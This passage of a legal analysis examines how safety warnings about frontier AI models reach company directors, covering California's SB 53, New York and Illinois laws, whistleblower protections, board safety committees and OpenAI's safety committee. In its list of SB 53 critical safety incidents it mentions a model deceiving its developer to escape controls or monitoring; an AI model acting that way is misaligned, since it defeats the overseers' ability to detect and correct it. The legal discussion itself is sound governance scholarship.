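Critics doubt that public benefit corporation status will change much when safety is expensive. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law supports their point. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The company doesn't have to use an outside standard or certifier unless its charter or bylaws require it.

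Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. She asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would reconsider some of their safeguards because of competition from Chinese models that are likely to answer whatever users ask. The balancing duty would not clearly prevent such a change, because a board could weigh competition heavily and still satisfy section 365(b).

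Defenders can answer that wide discretion also protects a cautious board. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, cited Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing an offer so far above the company's estimated value, even if they had considered Musk the wrong owner for an important public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

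The example fits the sale of a company, where Delaware law usually requires an ordinary board to seek the best price. It is less helpful for the release of a model, because an ordinary board can already delay a release if it thinks caution will eventually benefit the company. The status would matter more if the directors believed the delay would cost shareholders money they would never recover.

A charter has more legal force than a slogan. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, according to the Associated Press, but the words were not legally binding. Directors of a public benefit corporation have a statutory duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people it affects, though few people can enforce that duty. Founders can write a stricter duty into the charter, as OpenAI did by requiring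 its directors to consider only its mission when they decide questions of safety and security.

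## Laws that require safety information to reach directors

Shareholders can make an oversight claim much more easily if the directors ignored a breach of law and not only a danger, so the legal duties of AI developers matter. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, imposes specific safety duties on the largest developers and requires them to pass employees' warnings to their directors.

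### What SB 53 requires

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under section 22757.12, in the text that AGORA reproduces, each of them must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds that show when a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies to such a model, and how it reviews those safeguards before release. Another subject is "internal governance practices", but the statute does not require the board to approve or read the framework.

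A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments and their results. Normally every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

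A separate deadline applies to a "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

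The developer must report an incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The researcher's test result is not on this list, because the model has not hurt or deceived anyone. The email to the outside director therefore does not start either deadline. But if the test was part of the assessments under the framework, the company has to summarise the result in its transparency report.

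Suppose the email had instead described a model that was deceiving its monitors. SB 53 does not define "discovering" or specify whose discovery counts. On Lord Hoffmann's reasoning in *Meridian*, the researcher's knowledge would probably count as the company's discovery. If someone outside the company had told only the outside director, the company could dispute whether it had discovered anything. The director could avoid that dispute by forwarding the message the same day.

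Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents.

### From one employee to almost every director

Section 1107.1(e) of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added, requires a large developer to provide a channel for anonymous disclosures. Employees responsible for addressing catastrophic risks can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from such a risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The company must update the person who made the disclosure every month on its investigation and actions. At least once each quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors.

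This changes the position of the six directors who never received the researcher's email. If the researcher also uses the channel, the company has to give the warning to all seven directors. If all seven ignore it, a shareholder can make the same accusation against each of them, and only four are needed to sue without asking the board first. A large developer that never set up the channel would lack a reporting system that a statute specifically requires, which would put its directors in a position closer to that of Blue Bell's directors.

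The duty appears to cover every director. The statute makes an exception for any director accused in a disclosure, which would be unnecessary if the company could choose which directors to inform. The statute also refers to the disclosures themselves, so reporting only "three concerns received, all closed" would probably not be enough, though a company might be able to defend giving a fuller summary.

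Quarterly sharing can be slow. A company that shared its reports on 2 January and 30 June would arguably meet a quarterly requirement, yet a disclosure made on 3 January would not have been shared for almost six months. The model could be on sale long before then, so a researcher worried about a release next week also needs a faster route.

The exception for accused people partly solves the difficulty Ilya Sutskever faced at OpenAI, when he wanted to warn the independent directors without alerting Sam Altman. If the researcher accuses the chief executive of hiding the test, the company must still inform the other directors. However, the exception only removes the company's duty to share the disclosure with the accused person and does not forbid sharing it. The statute also does not specify who should run the channel. If the chief executive's own staff run it, the chief executive may hear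 about the accusation anyway.

Under the exception, a disclosure alleging that "the board" covered up a result arguably accuses all seven directors, so the company would have no duty to share it with any of them. The researcher can reduce this risk by naming only the people the evidence implicates.

### Whether the law protects an employee who emails one director

SB 53 forbids retaliation only for certain disclosures by a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests models for weapons abilities should qualify, but an engineer who only hears about the result probably does not, and neither does a contractor.

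The recipient matters too. SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells one of the following:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

An outside director is not an employee, so the researcher would have to rely on the third category. The company could reply that a single director, unlike the board, has no authority over its staff, for the same reasons that George Farley could not act alone at Applied Energetics. The researcher has a good response, because SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally, and it would be odd for the legislature to require companies to send disclosures to directors every quarter but let those companies punish an employee who wrote to a director on the first day. A court might well agree with the researcher, but none appears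 to have decided the point. The argument is easier if the director chairs a committee with power to investigate safety problems, and the objection does not arise if the recipient is the chief executive.

The list does not mention the anonymous channel either. A member of the safety team who receives the disclosures would probably count as a covered employee with authority to investigate, but an outside firm that runs a hotline might not. Anonymity itself gives some protection in practice.

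Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code is older and protects California employees generally, so the engineer could use it. It covers disclosures to a government agency, to a person with authority over the employee, or to another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation, so the same doubt arises about disclosure to a single director. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that somebody has broken a law or regulation, so the section does not protect a disclosure about a danger that is lawful.

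Section 1102.5 could still help the researcher in two ways. It forbids an employer from retaliating against an employee it believes may later make a protected disclosure, which would cover firing the researcher to prevent a report to the Attorney General. And in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a disclosure can qualify even if the recipient already knew about the violation, so the company could not defend itself by proving that the head of safety had seen the test first.

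The wording of the email therefore matters. The statement "The model gave serious help with a biological weapon" describes a danger. If the researcher adds that the planned release would skip a safeguard promised in the company's published framework, the email also describes a violation of SB 53 and falls within the subject matter of both sections.

Section 806 of the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also apply at a listed company. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of the securities regulator's rules. A report that a model is dangerous does not in itself fall into these categories. But it may be protected if the company has told investors that testing found no serious weapons risk, because the researcher's result suggests that the statement was false.

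The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports to federal agencies, to members of Congress, to supervisors, and to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate, discover or end misconduct. Whether an outside director works for the company in this sense is debatable. The safest outside director to report to is a member of the audit committee, because the Act requires that committee to set up a procedure for employees' complaints about accounting and auditing. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. The US Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that the employee does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

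The researcher can avoid most of this uncertainty by addressing the email to a manager and copying the director. If the manager is part of the problem, the researcher can write to a more senior executive or to the Attorney General. If a dismissed researcher shows that retaliation for a protected disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway, for independent reasons. The court can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and award legal fees to a researcher who wins.

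Leopold Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI predates SB 53, but it shows why the law's gaps matter. If the law had been in force, OpenAI could have questioned whether his job made him a covered employee and whether the directors who received his security memo were protected recipients.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's frontier AI law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires much the same framework as SB 53, but the company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. Developers must report an incident to an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe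 it did. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion.

The RAISE Act's reporting rules do not mention directors, and the Act has no channel for employees to report concerns. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped the whistleblower protections and outside audits in earlier drafts. Employees in New York can still use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects those who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health. Section 740 covers reports to supervisors and public bodies, so it is again unclear whether a report to an outside director would be protected.

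Illinois's law is closer to California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets a similar 72-hour deadline for reports to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Its employee channel is almost identical to California's, including the monthly updates, the quarterly sharing with officers and directors, and the exception for accused people, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois channel as stronger. The channel becomes compulsory on 1 January 2027.

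SB 315's main innovation is an annual independent third-party audit, starting in 2028. The auditor must check whether the company has substantially complied with its safety duties and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough power. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. The Act does not require anyone to give the report to the directors. They could read the public version, but a careful director would ask for the unredacted one, which the company must keep while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

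Employees cannot sue under SB 315. They have to rely on the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which since 2025 has listed board members among the people to whom an employee can safely report a violation or a substantial danger to the public. An employee in Illinois who emails one director therefore has clearer protection than the researcher in California.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is one way for a developer to comply with the EU's AI Act. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the most specific of the four about who should be responsible for what. Under Measure 8.1, a company can meet its commitment by giving four jobs to suitable people:

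- a board committee or an independent body oversees how the company manages the risks;
- the executives who run research and products manage the risks from their own work;
- at least one other executive, who does not run research or products, supports and monitors that work;
- someone such as the head of internal audit reports to the overseers on whether the system is adequate.

In a company with a single board, the outside directors would normally handle oversight. A small or medium-sized company can assign it mainly to one of them, and a warning to that director would then reach the person responsible for dealing with it. But the Code does not require companies to pass each employee's concern to the board. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the company does not retaliate against people who publish information or take it to the authorities, but this does not cover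 people who tell a director.

| Law | Who receives incident reports, and when | Do directors have to receive employees' warnings? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Yes, at least quarterly |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | Yes, at least quarterly |
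| EU Code | EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | No, but a board committee or independent body should oversee the risks |

### When ignoring a warning means ignoring the law

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published safety framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to sell any model with serious weapons abilities until outside experts have tested its safeguards. In the email, the researcher reports that the new model has such abilities and that the company plans to release it on Friday without the outside test. Directors who allowed the release would be knowingly letting the company break the law, whereas without SB 53 they might have called it a business risk and relied on *Citigroup*.

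However, the company writes its own promises. If its framework commits managers only to "consider appropriate safeguards", the same release might not be a violation. SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk or give any official the power to block a model. A broader California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The California Legislature's analysis described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety.

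A company can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification, so it could apparently weaken the promise, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later. Minutes showing that the directors did this just after reading the researcher's email would look bad, but they would also show a deliberate decision, which courts are reluctant to second-guess. A cautious company that makes firm promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises.

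The disclosure duties still give a warned director a specific objection to raise. Directors can disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe enough, but a transparency report that omits a known bad result from the company's own assessments is much harder to defend. The director can ask colleagues to delay publication until the report is accurate. If the company then reports the result honestly and releases the model anyway, it may have fully complied with SB 53, and a shareholder would again have to argue about business risk.

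The type of violation also affects what a shareholder could recover for the company. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so a suit over the penalty alone would hardly be worthwhile. The shareholder would want the directors to pay for the much larger losses that followed the attack, and would have to show that the ignored violation caused those losses. The shareholder could plausibly show this if the company skipped an outside test that would have exposed the weakness, but it would be much harder if the only violation was a missing paragraph in a transparency report.

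### Whether federal law will override the states

As of early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced these state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts to override state AI laws by other means. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state rules. None of these is a statute, and the voluntary White House Accord that six companies signed in September does not override state law either.

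The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that Trahan's office expected the bill to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The revised bill's full text was not yet public at the end of November.

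*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised approach has better prospects than it did in the summer because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Even the original wording might leave in place the rule that sends employees' warnings to directors, since internal reporting channels are not among the bill's three areas. A developer could argue that the channel is part of risk transparency. California would answer that the requirement is an employment rule, which is why the legislature put it in the Labor Code.

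## How a board committee changes who knows and who is liable

Under SB 53, an employee's warning can take months to reach the directors. A board that wants to hear sooner can make a few of its members responsible for safety. Suppose the company in the example has a safety committee of three outside directors, and the researcher emails the weapons result to the committee's chair. The other two committee members and the four directors who aren't on the committee get no copy.

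### What a committee can do

Section 141(c) of Delaware's company statute allows a board to create committees of one or more directors. Only directors can be members, so an outside scientist can advise a safety committee but cannot vote on it. The board or the by-laws can give a committee almost any of the board's powers to run the business. A committee cannot change the by-laws, and it cannot approve or recommend anything that the statute requires shareholders to vote on, such as a merger or a charter amendment, except the election or removal of directors. Some companies formed before July 1996 face further restrictions.

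Neither limit covers the release of a product, so the board could let the safety committee stop a release, order more tests or hire outside evaluators. Unless the company's rules differ, a majority of a committee's members is a quorum and a majority of those present decides. Two of the three members could therefore stop the model's release, so the warned director would have to persuade only one colleague, rather than the three needed at a fully attended board meeting. The full board can normally take the power back, though the directors who want the release would then have to vote for it.

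The board usually describes the committee's job in a committee charter, which is separate from the company's charter. Delaware's statute does not prescribe what a committee charter must say, and a vague one can leave nobody responsible for a warning. A committee in charge of "responsible AI" might spend its year on privacy and biased answers. Its charter should name the dangers it covers, such as a model giving serious help with weapons, and say who handles risks that overlap with another committee's work. If the audit committee oversees cybersecurity, each committee may assume that the other is watching for theft of the model's weights.

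The charter should also specify what managers must send the committee, because otherwise managers decide what it hears, as Blue Bell's did. A workable rule might require the head of safety to send the committee, within two days, every test result above a threshold in the company's published framework.

A committee that only reviews releases cannot stop one, so its members can act on the researcher's email only by persuading management or the full board. The committee could refuse a release itself if its approval were required.

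A quarterly summary to the full board is enough for routine results, but the charter should require the chair to send urgent results to every director immediately. A chair who knows about this deadline and deliberately misses it has disregarded a specific duty, which is easier to prove than disregard of a general one.

### Whether an email to the chair is notice to the company

The email is more likely to count as notice to the company if it goes to the committee's chair than if it goes to an outside director with no special role. If the committee's charter makes the chair responsible for receiving safety concerns, or the company tells people to send them to the chair, the email is much like one sent to a published address for safety reports. The argument for notice is weaker if the committee only reads management's quarterly reports, because its chair is not obviously the right person to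 receive outsiders' complaints.

Imputation also becomes easier, because a weapons result is clearly material to the chair's duties. A Delaware company could still cite *Arnold*, in which the state's Supreme Court said directors are not agents in the ordinary course of their service, and argue that this service includes chairing a committee. Survivors of an attack would reply that the board had given this director a particular job and that the email concerned it.

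Justice Depue took the view in *Christopher* that notice to the assembled board is notice to the company, which suggests a middle position. A committee with the board's power over releases acts as the board on that subject, so notice to the committee at a meeting should have the same effect. The chair alone is not the committee unless the board has appointed a committee of one, and no Delaware court appears to have decided whether an email to the chair of a larger committee is enough. Under California's Civil Code, the survivors would have the better argument even without a committee, and the chair's role strengthens that argument.

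A committee can also help survivors who seek punitive damages in California. The company can argue that a lone outside director has no power to ratify a release, but it could hardly argue the same about a committee that had final authority over releases and approved the model after reading the email.

### What members must do and what other directors may assume

The chair has the same duties as any warned director but more ways to carry them out. The chair can put the email on the committee's agenda, ask the head of safety to repeat the test and invite the researcher to explain the result in person. The other two members should get the email at once so that they can act on it too. If the committee can only advise the full board, it has to do so before the release date.

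Section 141(e) protects committee members, like the full board, when they rely in good faith on officers' reports, but they should be careful about dismissing the email as one employee's opinion. In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), a case about Regions Bank, Chancellor McCormick treated a disgruntled former executive's complaint as a red flag. According to *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and colleagues, courts had traditionally regarded such complaints as mere accusations. McCormick also held that several warnings can together be a red flag even if none would be on its own. The bank's directors had not ignored the problem, but they took a year and a half to end the unlawful practice while they planned how to replace the revenue, and she held that this delay supported an inference of bad faith. A safety committee that knew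 a release would break the law and put off dealing with it until after a profitable launch would face the same criticism.

Section 141(e) lets the four directors outside the committee rely in good faith on the committee's reports. If the committee reports that it has examined the weapons tests and found the safeguards adequate, the other directors can vote for the release without reading the test log. But a director who has separately received the researcher's email, and can see that it contradicts the committee's report, should ask about the discrepancy before voting.

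It is less clear what the four may assume if the committee reports nothing. The statute protects reliance on information, opinions, reports and statements, and silence is none of these. They could still argue in their defense that they knew nothing of the danger, but that becomes less convincing the longer they go without asking what the committee does. The board keeps its duty of oversight after delegating the work, so it must make some effort to check that the committee is functioning.

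English and German law are more explicit about this. In *Re Barings (No 5)* (1999), a case about the bank that a rogue trader ruined, an English judge held that directors who delegate a task must still supervise how others carry it out. Section 107(3) of the German Aktiengesetz requires supervisory board committees to report regularly to the full board.

### Committees that did too little

A Delaware case about the software company SolarWinds shows that the state's courts will tolerate a long silence about a serious risk between a committee and the full board. Businesses and government agencies used SolarWinds software to manage their networks. In December 2020 it emerged that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update that up to 18,000 customers had received. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity. One of them heard a cybersecurity briefing from management in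 February 2019 but did not report it to the full board. Shareholders alleged that the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack came to light.

Vice Chancellor Glasscock dismissed the plaintiffs' claim in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. He considered the reporting between the committees and the board subpar, but a reporting system existed and he saw no sign that anyone had acted in bad faith. On that reasoning, directors would not be liable because members of a safety committee carelessly failed to pass on a warning.

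The researcher's email is a stronger warning than the general briefing about risks that the committee heard in SolarWinds. It describes what this model did in a particular test, a week before its release, so it is much harder to forget innocently. Glasscock also reasoned that, where no statute or regulation applies, directors use their business judgement to decide how hard to try to prevent outsiders' crimes against the company. Those crimes would include the theft of a model's weights by spies. But a large developer must explain in its SB 53 framework how it secures the weights of unreleased models, and must then follow that framework.

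Shareholders did better against Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric vehicle parts in China. Kandi disclosed in 2014 that its financial controls were weak, and in 2017 announced that it would have to restate several years of accounts. It had an audit committee throughout, but the committee met only sporadically and for less than an hour at a time, and allegedly left the problems to the managers it was supposed to supervise.

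In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), Vice Chancellor Laster allowed the claim to proceed, inferring that the committee's members knew about the weak controls and had not made a good-faith effort to fix them. Because the company had agreed that it had no more relevant records to produce, he also inferred that any meeting or review missing from the documents had probably not happened. A safety committee that met once a year for forty minutes and approved sixty slides would be in a similar position, particularly if the company had publicly admitted that its testing was inadequate.

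The two rulings are easy to reconcile because the shareholders in SolarWinds did not show that the committees were a sham, whereas Kandi's audit committee faced an admitted problem and barely met.

### Boeing before and after its safety committee

Boeing is the best comparison because the same judge considered oversight claims against its directors twice, once before and once after the company reformed its board.

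The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) concerned the two 737 MAX crashes. Boeing's board had no committee or regular discussion devoted to aircraft safety, and allegedly no established route for employees' safety complaints. Its audit committee was responsible only for risk in general. After the first crash, the directors allegedly accepted management's assurances and treated the accident mainly as a public relations problem. On 7 September 2021, Vice Chancellor Zurn allowed shareholders to proceed on both kinds of oversight claim: claims that the board had failed to set up a system for monitoring safety, and that it had then ignored the first crash, which she held was a red flag.

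The parties settled that November for $237.5 million, paid to the company, and a long list of reforms. Boeing now had an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, and it promised that at least three directors would have expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety. It also set up an internal safety organisation that reported to the committee.

*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes how the new system worked before a panel blew out of a 737-9 in January 2024. The board had twelve members, met at least every two months and discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Managers sent the committee reports on known risks, on recent accidents and their causes, and on a programme through which employees could raise concerns. Boeing aimed to inform the board or the committee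 of a serious accident within 24 hours if practicable. The audit committee received a yearly report on whether the company was complying with the law.

The safety committee met within a day of the blowout and twice more over the following week. Some of its members were due to join an inspection of the factory, which took place on 18 January.

On 13 August 2026, Zurn dismissed the shareholders' claims. The shareholders had called almost every problem in the directors' papers a red flag. She objected that this risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Many of the reports described ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic. Others described problems that had not caused the blowout, such as tools and debris left inside aircraft.

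The hardest reports for the directors to explain were about employees who had wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. Managers told the audit committee in 2023 that the rate of these errors had been steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. Zurn still saw no red flag, because the same reports described new training, simpler instructions and research into the causes. A committee at an AI developer could use the same defence if managers kept reporting that a model's safeguards were weak but also showed that they were working seriously to fix them. That defence would be less persuasive if the company meant to release the model before finishing the work.

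The lack of detail in some board papers also helped the directors. Two yearly compliance reports mentioned investigation letters and formal actions from the federal aviation regulator, but the shareholders could not show that the board knew what each letter or action was about. The shareholders also alleged that several employees had suffered retaliation for raising concerns. Zurn disregarded those accounts because the complaint did not allege that the board knew about them, or that it had in bad faith failed to set up a system that would have informed it. So if managers tell a safety committee only that "two tests exceeded internal thresholds", its members may be safer from liability than if they had read the researcher's email, though a careful member would ask which tests.

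Shareholders also alleged that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. The records showed that managers had postponed production increases when defects or supplier problems required it, and Zurn thought this was evidence that the directors had acted in good faith. An AI developer's minutes would similarly help its directors if they showed that the committee had delayed an earlier launch over a bad test.

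Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, calls the opinion one of the most detailed descriptions a Delaware court has given of adequate oversight of a central risk. The note recommends that boards record who is responsible for each problem and what that person is doing about it, as Boeing's papers did.

The committee was only one of several differences that could explain why the two cases came out differently. In the second case, Boeing's full board also discussed safety at every meeting, so the case does not show what would have happened if the committee had kept the information to itself. The first case concerned fatal crashes involving the design of flight software, while the second concerned a blowout that followed a repair mistake and caused eight minor injuries. As Debevoise notes, shareholders in the second case did not argue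 that Boeing lacked a reporting system, so Zurn did not have to decide whether the new one was adequate. Both rulings came before trial and rested largely on what the shareholders alleged.

The dismissal also does not show that the committee made Boeing's aircraft safer. After the blowout, the aviation regulator's audit found 97 alleged instances of noncompliance.

Yim and colleagues see the ruling as a return to a stricter view of oversight claims, after several years in which judges had allowed more of them to proceed. They also think the facts of the case were unusually favourable to the directors, who had spent years overhauling safety and had never deliberately chosen to break the law. An AI developer's directors should therefore be cautious about relying on the ruling if they set up a safety committee only weeks before a disaster.

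Zurn also did not consider committee members separately from other directors. She did not need to, because she found no red flags in anything the board or its committees had received. If she had found one in a paper that only the safety committee saw, she would have had to decide whether the other directors could be liable for ignoring it. They probably could not have been, unless the committee had passed the warning on, because Delaware courts judge knowledge and bad faith director by director.

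### Protection for directors and evidence for victims

A working committee protects directors from shareholder lawsuits in two ways. Its meetings and papers are evidence that the board tried to monitor the danger, which makes it hard for a shareholder to claim that the board had no monitoring system at all. The committee also keeps detailed knowledge among a few people. If all three members of the safety committee ignore the researcher's email and tell nobody, the shareholder can accuse only three of the seven directors of bad faith, one short of the four needed to sue without first asking the board.

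The same three directors are more exposed to personal liability. They accepted responsibility for this danger, they may have been chosen for their expertise, and they cannot say they expected someone else to deal with it. A bankruptcy administrator could still sue them, as Teligent's administrator sued its directors.

A committee that discussed the weapons result while it had power over the release gives survivors of the attack strong evidence that the company knew about it. The committee can therefore make it easier for third parties to win damages from the company and harder for shareholders to recover that money from the directors.

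A board that tries to limit its directors' liability by having a small committee hear everything and report little creates other legal risks. If emails or minutes showed that the directors had set up the committee to keep most of the board ignorant, a court could treat the arrangement itself as bad faith. At a large developer, the arrangement would probably also break SB 53's rule on sharing employees' formal disclosures with the directors.

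Shareholders can also inspect a committee's minutes and the papers connected with its actions, much as they can inspect the full board's, so they are more likely to find a warning in those records than in the chair's email.

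## Safety committees and mission trusts at AI companies

The example company has one board, with only shareholders above it. An employee at OpenAI or Anthropic could warn more people, because each company has placed part of the power over safety outside the board that runs the business. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company holds that power, and at Anthropic a trust elects most of the directors. The rules about warning a director do not apply straightforwardly to either body.

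### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. By February 2025, the committee could delay a major release until the company dealt with the committee's safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the original nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object, subject to conditions. Delaware's conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and California's in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025).

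Under these conditions, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and the company must contractually give it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. If the researcher in the example worked at OpenAI, the committee could stop the model without proving that the biological-weapons result had crossed a threshold.

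The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the nonprofit's board and cannot sit on the company's, but he can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings as an observer. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had received Ilya Sutskever's memo a year earlier; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

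Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter was also a director of the company in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan. The other committee members therefore have to supervise a company they also help run.

### The rule that only the mission counts

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The company's charter requires directors to consider only that mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a charter change the usual rules on how a board manages the business.

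The rule is much stricter than the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation. An ordinary benefit corporation could refuse to buy the $3 billion safeguard in the earlier example for its shareholders' sake, but OpenAI's directors could not give that reason. They could still argue that a delay would be bad for humanity because it would let a less careful competitor build the technology first. A court would find it hard to tell that argument from a commercial one without evidence of a commercial motive, such as an email in which someone wrote that the company needed the launch before its share sale.

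A director who knowingly decided a safety question based on the share price would violate the company's charter, which is strong evidence of bad faith. Section 365(c) shields directors from damages for failing to balance interests properly, but it would probably not protect this director, because the charter allows only one interest to be considered on safety questions.

The effect of the rule and the committee depends largely on what counts as a safety question. *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI has not publicly said how it interprets "safety and security" or published the contract that gives the committee its approval right. If the company treats a launch date as a business matter, the rule and the committee may have no effect on it.

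Few people can enforce the conditions. The California memorandum binds only its parties, so neither the researcher nor the victims of an attack could sue to enforce it. The parties must take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The attorneys general are better able to enforce the conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice says the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". The public therefore has a representative, although Delaware's provisions on public benefit corporations give outsiders no right to sue.

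### Whether telling Kolter tells OpenAI

The nonprofit and the company are separate legal persons, so a warning can reach one without reaching the other. If the researcher emails Kolter, the nonprofit probably has notice because he chairs its safety committee, but he is not a director or officer of the company that sells the model. Survivors of an attack could argue that the company had agreed to submit safety decisions to his committee, which made him a natural person to warn. The company would cite *Marseilles Extension Railway*, in which even a director of two companies did not automatically give one notice of what he knew from the other.

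An email to every member of the committee is safer, because the others also sit on the company's board.

Information travels more reliably in the opposite direction. Kolter must receive everything the company regularly shares with its board, and anything else it shares with the board about safety. If the company gives its directors the quarterly disclosures that SB 53 requires, he should get them too. But an email from the researcher to one of the company's outside directors might never reach him. The California memorandum covers information shared with "the PBC Board" rather than with individual directors. Delaware's statement refers to information shared with "PBC directors", which slightly strengthens the argument that he should see the email.

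Neither document sets a deadline for telling the committee about an emergency, comparable to Boeing's 24-hour target for serious accidents.

### How the committee has used its power

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, one of the groups now suing five AI developers, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory". He saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett expected the safety committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

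Kolter later gave some evidence for Bartlett's view. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony contradicts the claim that the committee never acts, but without knowing which models it delayed, or for how long, we can't tell whether it could prevail in a serious dispute with management.

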